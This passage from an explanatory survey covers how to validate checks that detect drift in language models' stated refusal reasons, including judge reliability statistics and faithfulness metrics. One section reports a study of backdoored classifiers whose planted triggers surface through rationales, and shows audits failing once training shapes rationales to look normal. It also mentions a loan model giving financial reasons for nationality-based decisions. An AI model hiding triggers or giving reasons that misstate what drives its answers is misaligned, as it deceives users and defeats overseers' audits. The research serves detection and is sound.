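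These rates count a pair if any of its five rewordings changed the verdict, so the rate per rewording in the first case is between 2.6% and 12.9%. The higher of the two reported rates also depends heavily on one difficult collection, where the classifiers had originally judged only 27% to 53% of the pairs correctly. With three possible labels, many of those correct verdicts were probably lucky guesses. Without that collection, the average falls to about 16.5%.

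The classifiers labeled two sentences as having the same meaning but then gave them different verdicts. This is the more worrying result for a drift check, because a judge like this could put two wordings of one reason in different groups.

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger (2024), in *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?*, tried to separate errors caused by phrasing from errors caused by a hard problem. They collected 7,782 paraphrases, written by people, of 1,000 reasoning problems. In some of these, a model had to decide whether a new fact makes a conclusion more or less likely. If a bowling ball falls in the gutter, for instance, a strike is less likely. Their measure is the probability that a model is either right on both of two paraphrases or wrong on both:

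P = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²]

where θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right, and E is the average over all problems. Suppose a model gets 80% of all paraphrases right. If it gets every paraphrase right on eight problems and every paraphrase wrong on two, P is 1, and the phrasing makes no difference. If it gets four out of five paraphrases right on every problem, P is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and all its errors come from the phrasing.

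RoBERTa, the most accurate model overall, scored around 0.9 for consistency across paraphrases. On one set of problems it was right 84.6% of the time and scored 0.901, so phrasing accounted for about 38% of the variance in whether it was right. Models were usually more consistent on paraphrases written by machines than on those written by people, so testing an entailment judge only on machine-written pairs would probably make it look more consistent than it is. A consistent model can also be inaccurate. A crude model that looked only at short runs of words scored a perfect 1 for consistency on one type of problem but got only about half of the answers right.

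Today a tester would more likely prompt a general language model than use one of these classifiers. *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* (2026) tested two smaller models against its own entailment labels on 315 pairs of Hebrew texts. GPT-5.4 mini matched 73.7% of the labels and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched 79.9%, close to the weaker of two human annotators, who matched 82.9% and 89.1%. The texts in these pairs were probably easier to tell apart than two reasons for declining the same letter. Many of the contradictions were made by swapping a name or changing a number, and the neutral pairs combined texts from different documents.

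Some evidence also suggests that newer judges depend less on exact wording. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) tested whether GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 could find the step where a piece of reasoning went wrong. After another model reworded that step, accuracy went from 61.1% to 62.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 58.6% to 58.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. This is encouraging, but finding an error is a different task from judging entailment, and these figures, too, cover only average accuracy.

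The wording of the judge's instructions can also affect its verdicts. *JudgeSense* (2026) scores a judge by how often its verdicts match when it is given the same item under two equivalent instructions. A score below 0.8 means that rewording the instruction changes more than one verdict in five. A tester could calculate this score for several ways of asking whether one reason entails another, and should choose the instruction before seeing any replies.

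### Agreement between raters

To find out how often a judge is right, the tester needs people to label pairs of reasons, and people disagree as well. The percentage of labels on which two raters agree can be misleading, because even raters who guess will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa, written κ, allows for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Suppose two people label 100 pairs of reasons "same" or "different" and agree on 90. If each of them says "same" half the time, chance agreement is 0.50 and κ is 0.80. If each says "same" for 80 of the pairs, chance agreement is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and κ is only 0.69.

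In their study of norm-breaking training, Nguyen and colleagues report κ for people and for models. The two researchers who sorted the rationales reached 0.79 for LLaMA, 0.84 for Qwen and 0.77 for Pixtral. Two model judges, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, separately scored 16,362 replies on four scales, with these results:

| What the judges scored | κ between the two model judges |
|---|---|
| Whether the reply follows or breaks the norm | 0.85 |
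| Whether it is correct by the original rule | 0.75 |
| How explicitly it states and follows its stance | 0.47 |
| Whether the stated rule matches the action | 0.25 |

The match between rule and action is the closest of the four to an entailment judgment, and it has by far the lowest agreement. Nguyen and colleagues think the two judges had different thresholds for a partial match. Most of LLaMA's replies matched, which raises chance agreement and may also have lowered κ. The finding that nearly all of LLaMA's wrong replies paired a wrong rule with a fitting action depends on this scale, so it is less reliable than the finding that LLaMA's reasons became self-interested, which comes from the human coders.

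As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, the agreement between the human coders doesn't show that the model judges were right, because the people and the models labelled different things. To validate an entailment judge, people need to label the same pairs as the judge, preferably without knowing which version of the model wrote each reason.

A classifier can give consistent labels that are wrong. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan's classifier gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it scored 600 replies again. It also agreed with reviewers on 96% of the replies that took a clear position, though the reviewers were Kaplan himself, who labelled 20 replies, and an AI assistant that labelled 60. When the same classifier was used to detect harmful medical advice, it recognized only 77% of the answers known to be harmful, and it would presumably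 have missed most of the same answers if run again.

### Correcting for known errors

A tester who knows how often the judge makes mistakes can allow for them when measuring drift, the share of pairs in which the old and new reasons differ in meaning. For example, human labels might show that the judge calls 10% of equivalent pairs different and 5% of different pairs equivalent.

If the true drift is 20%, the judge flags 95% of the pairs that really differ, which is 19% of all pairs. It also flags 10% of the remaining 80%, which is another 8%. The tester therefore sees drift of 27%. To recover the true figure, the tester subtracts the 10% false alarm rate and divides by the difference between the two flagging rates:

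(0.27 − 0.10) / (0.95 − 0.10) = 0.17 / 0.85 = 0.20

The general formula is

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

where p is the share of pairs the judge flags, q₁ is its sensitivity (the share of different pairs it flags) and q₀ is its specificity (the share of equivalent pairs it accepts). Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that act as judges, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it by the same steps as in the example.

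The result is only as accurate as the estimated error rates. If the judge misses 15% of equivalent pairs instead of 10%, the same measured drift of 27% corresponds to a true drift of 15%. If it misses only 5%, the true drift is about 24%. A sample of 100 equivalent pairs with ten misses can't rule out either rate.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied this correction to pairs of texts and estimated the uncertainty in the corrected results. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of points from different reviews of a scientific paper as similar or dissimilar. On 164 labelled pairs, it correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones. The study used these rates to correct its results for 65,704 pairs, then repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time with a new random selection of papers and new error rates consistent with the labelled sample.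 The resulting interval is valid only if the error rates are the same across all the pairs, which the study states as an assumption.

The correction doesn't help when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this problem in an audit of AI agents, where the judge reported no failures in one batch of conversations. If the judge's specificity is perfect, the formula gives a true rate of zero whatever its sensitivity. The tester then needs independent human labels to distinguish a model whose stated reasons haven't changed from a judge that misses the change.

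The formula also corrects only the share of pairs that differ, not the total variation distance between groups of reasons, where a single wrong verdict can cause a larger error.

### Do a judge's errors cancel out?

Estimating a judge's error rates takes a lot of human labelling, but Kaplan argues that the errors largely don't matter when the aim is to detect a change. If the same judge scores both versions of a model and has the same biases each time, the biases cancel in the comparison. He adds that a change lying entirely within the judge's blind spots would still go undetected.

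Even with constant error rates, the cancellation is only partial. Subtracting one judged rate from another gives

judged change = (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true change

With the rates from the example, the multiplier is 0.85, so a true rise of 20 percentage points appears as 17. The false alarms cancel out, but the missed cases still shrink the measured change. Its direction is correct, which may be enough for many purposes.

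The argument fails if the update changes the check's error rates, which can happen just because the model writes differently. Suppose a judge decides whether each refusal cites concern about blame. The old version cites it in 30% of refusals. The judge recognizes 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, so the measured rate is 34%. The new version cites it in 35% of refusals, but so briefly that the judge recognizes only 60% of them. If the judge still wrongly flags 10% of the rest, the measured rate falls to 27.5% even though the true rate rose.

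An entailment check has the same problem when training changes the model's writing style. Suppose both versions always give the reason about deception, but the new version writes more tersely. The judge wrongly marks the reasons as different in 10% of pairs within the old version and 30% of pairs that mix the two styles. Subtracting the null test's result still leaves 20 points of drift that doesn't exist, and the Rogan–Gladen formula with the old error rates gives 24%. The null test can't detect this error because both of its samples come from the same version and share a style.

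Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, provide evidence that style can have this effect. They told eight models to answer questions in increasingly terse language, which some users do to save money. They then used a small NLI classifier to test whether each terse reply and the model's normal reply entailed each other. On artificial pairs constructed to be equivalent, the classifier's miss rate rose from 2.9% to 28.6% and then to 50% as the text became terser.

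With the mildest clipping, 51.9% of the replies from six of the models were correct but failed to match the normal reply, even though only the instructions had changed and not the weights. Adeyemi and colleagues describe this as a difference in surface text and don't claim that the content changed. Some of the mismatches may reflect a real loss of content, though, since a short reply can leave out steps, and mutual entailment should fail when it does. If a drift check gave this result after an update, the tester would be unsure whether the model had dropped some reasons or only become brief.

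A judge can also be better at assessing one model's answers than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measures this with Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 0 for a judge that guesses and 1 for a perfect judge, and the correction divides by it. The table gives J for two judges marking two models' answers to exam questions.

| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
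|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |

The gaps in maths could be due to chance, but those in biology could not. When Fiedler corrected both models' biology results with a single set of error rates, one comparison favoured the wrong model with apparent confidence. In simulations with a poor judge and a large gap in J, correcting this way was worse than not correcting.

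Two versions of one model may be more alike than Gemma and Qwen, which come from different developers. But Guo's comparison of paper reviews showed that an update can change a model's writing a great deal. This objection probably doesn't undermine Kaplan's largest results, because scores from a second judge, made by another developer and using a seven-point scale, showed the same large changes. A drift of 5 points would be harder to defend.

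Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before relying on shared error rates. For a drift check, people would label pairs within the old version, pairs within the new version and pairs that mix the two. The tester then has to pay for new labels after every update, an expense the cancelling argument was meant to avoid. A cheaper option is to have a model rewrite all the reasons in one neutral style before judging, as Guo did with the critiques. The rewriting model might drop or add a reason, so someone would still have to compare a sample with the originals.

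### Same answer, different knowledge

Human labels can show whether a judge reads text correctly, but not whether a measure of faithfulness works, because nobody can identify a model's true reasons by reading what it writes. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) address this with a method called causal diagnosticity, in which they plant the reasons in the model so that they know what those reasons are.

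One way to validate a measure of faithfulness is to edit two copies of a model so that they give the same answer for different reasons. For example, one copy learns that Rihanna is a researcher, and the other learns that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether Rihanna is a singer. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second. For the first copy, a good measure should score this explanation higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer, not a singer."

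The diagnosticity of a measure F is the share of cases in which it does:

D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ 1[F(M, e) > F(M, e′)]

Here Z is the set of explanation pairs, M is one of the edited copies, e is the explanation faithful to M, and e′ is the other copy's explanation. The term in brackets is 1 when e scores higher than e′ and 0 otherwise. A measure that picks at random and never ties would score 0.5.

Zaman and Srivastava built pairs for four tasks. The first is fact-checking, as in the Rihanna example. In the analogy task, a model completes "Athens is to Greece like Paris is to ...", and one copy has learned that some capitals have moved, so it can rely only on Paris being a city in France. In object counting, a model says how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, even for a copy that has learned that a countertop is a fruit and a grape is furniture. The fourth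 task uses 200 multi-step reasoning questions, with one of the facts changed in two different ways that leave the answer the same.

They tested seven measures on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. One of them, CC-SHAP, appears twice below because it works both for explanations that follow the answer and for reasoning that precedes it. Each range covers eight results, from four tasks and two models.

| Measure | What it tests | Diagnosticity |
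|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Does the explanation mention an inserted word that changed the answer? | 0.000 |
| Simulatability | Does the explanation help another model predict the answer? | 0.005 to 0.077 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Do the same input words contribute to the answer and the explanation? | 0.345 to 0.898 |
| CC-SHAP, reasoning before the answer | The same question, for the reasoning | 0.318 to 0.939 |
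| Early answering | Does cutting the reasoning short affect the answer? | 0.286 to 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Does replacing the reasoning with dots affect the answer? | 0.266 to 0.824 |
| Adding mistakes | Does inserting a mistake into the reasoning affect the answer? | 0.405 to 0.599 |
| Reworded reasoning | Does the answer stay the same when the reasoning has new wording? | 0.509 to 0.609 |

Counterfactual edits and simulatability score near zero largely because they usually give both explanations the same score, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. A score of 0.000 therefore means that the measure never scored the faithful explanation higher, not that it tends to score unfaithful ones higher. The measures that alter the reasoning did far better when Zaman and Srivastava recorded how much the answer's probability changed, instead of only whether the answer changed. When they recorded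 only whether it changed, rewording scored between 0.025 and 0.278 on Qwen.

Rewording was the most reliable measure, scoring above 0.5 in all eight results and significantly so in five. Even at its best, it picked the faithful explanation only about six times in ten. Other measures scored higher on one task but well below 0.5 on another. On the multi-step questions, none was significantly better than chance.

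The edits may explain some of the weak results. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt instead of changing the weights. They checked whether each edited copy assigned a higher probability to the faithful explanation than to the unfaithful one. It nearly always did in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task, so the analogy scores are poor evidence about the measures. A second editing method, which does change the weights, generally gave lower scores. The researchers also wrote most of the explanations to fit the edits. Qwen's own explanations often omitted the planted fact.

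None of these measures is a drift score, but the edited copies would make good test material for one. They behave like two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons, so an entailment judge should mark "researcher" and "lawyer" as different. However, an entailment check cannot measure whether the explanations are faithful, because its score depends only on the texts. If the two copies exchanged explanations, both would become unfaithful, but the judge would still find two different reasons and the total variation distance would be exactly the same.

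### Rationales that expose a planted trigger

A planted fault can also show whether rationales contain useful evidence in practice. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) studied text classifiers with a hidden trigger, an input feature that makes the model give a label an attacker chose. The auditor doesn't know the trigger and can only ask the model for a label and a short rationale.

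The Groundedness Drift score is higher when the rationale shares fewer words with the input. The auditor calculates it for 256 clean examples and sets a threshold for each label that should flag about 5% of clean inputs. A person reviews any input that scores above the threshold for its label.

The word "drift" can cause confusion because here it means a difference between a rationale and the input it explains. Liu and Zou don't compare a model before and after an update. They measure overlapping words instead of entailment, so a rationale that puts the input's meaning in entirely new words would look like drift.

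The audit worked well when the attacker had tampered only with the labels. Liu and Zou tested two seven-billion-parameter models on five datasets with four kinds of attack, for a total of 40 combinations. In 39 of them, the score separated triggered inputs from clean ones with a value of at least 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. The auditor flagged no more than 3.7% of clean inputs. In the remaining combination, the value was 0.749 and about half of the triggered inputs went undetected.

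The results were much worse when the training also taught the model to give rationales that fitted the input. On the one dataset where Liu and Zou tried this, the score fell to between 0.37 and 0.57, which is no better than guessing. A fuller audit, which also checks whether the passages the model quotes support its label, raised the score to between 0.63 and 0.67. Even with a threshold that flagged 10% of clean inputs, between 46% and 63% of triggered inputs still produced the attacker's label undetected.

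The first result shows that a rationale that fits the input badly can reveal a problem even if it doesn't name the cause. The loan model would probably have passed this audit, because it gave ordinary financial reasons for decisions based on nationality. The second result suggests that any check validated on changes nobody tried to hide may fail when training has shaped the reasons to look normal.

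### Designing a full validation

A convincing validation of an entailment check would use at least four conditions, each with a known answer. No published study appears to have run all four. For the job reference, they could look like this:

| Condition | How to produce it | Expected entailment result | Expected behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | Sample the old version twice. | No drift beyond the noise | No change |
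| Style-only update | Fine-tune the old version on its own refusals, rewritten more briefly but with every reason intact. | No drift beyond the noise, though embedding distance may rise | No change |
| Reason-only change | Fine-tune it on the same refusals, with blame in place of deception. | Drift that grows with the share of refusals citing blame | No change |
| Behaviour change with the same reasons | Train it to write the letter for everyone except journalists, and to cite the employer whenever it declines. | No drift among the refusals | Most users now get the letter |

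The unchanged model provides the null test. The style-only update tests whether the judge's errors cancel. If the drift score rises after the style-only update, people should label pairs from both versions to find out whether the judge is missing equivalent reasons or the training accidentally changed the reasons.

The reason-only change tests sensitivity. Following Kaplan's graded doses, the tester could train versions in which 10%, 25% and 50% of the refusals cite blame instead of deception. If each refusal gives one reason and there are enough samples, the total variation distance should approach 0.10, 0.25 and 0.50. If it stays near zero, the judge may be treating the two reasons as the same.

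This condition is also the hardest to produce. Kutasov and colleagues found that changing the reasons in training data can change what a model does, so the tester can't assume the behaviour has stayed the same. The tester can check this with the follow-up requests and edited letters described earlier. A version whose behaviour changed belongs in a different condition.

An entailment check should find no change in the last condition, because the stated reason is the same as before. A test of outcomes would catch the changed behaviour only if it included requests from users who aren't journalists. A measure of faithfulness should change in both this condition and the reason-only condition, because in each the stated reason no longer matches what decides the answer.

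Validating a check takes more than one model in each condition. If a check raises no false alarms in 20 style-only updates, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as 14%. The updates should differ in style and training seed, and the questions should cover more than false documents. It would also help if one team trained the versions and another ran the check without knowing which is which. Otherwise, a tester who knows that blame has replaced deception may choose a judge, an instruction or a grouping rule that happens to separate those two reasons.
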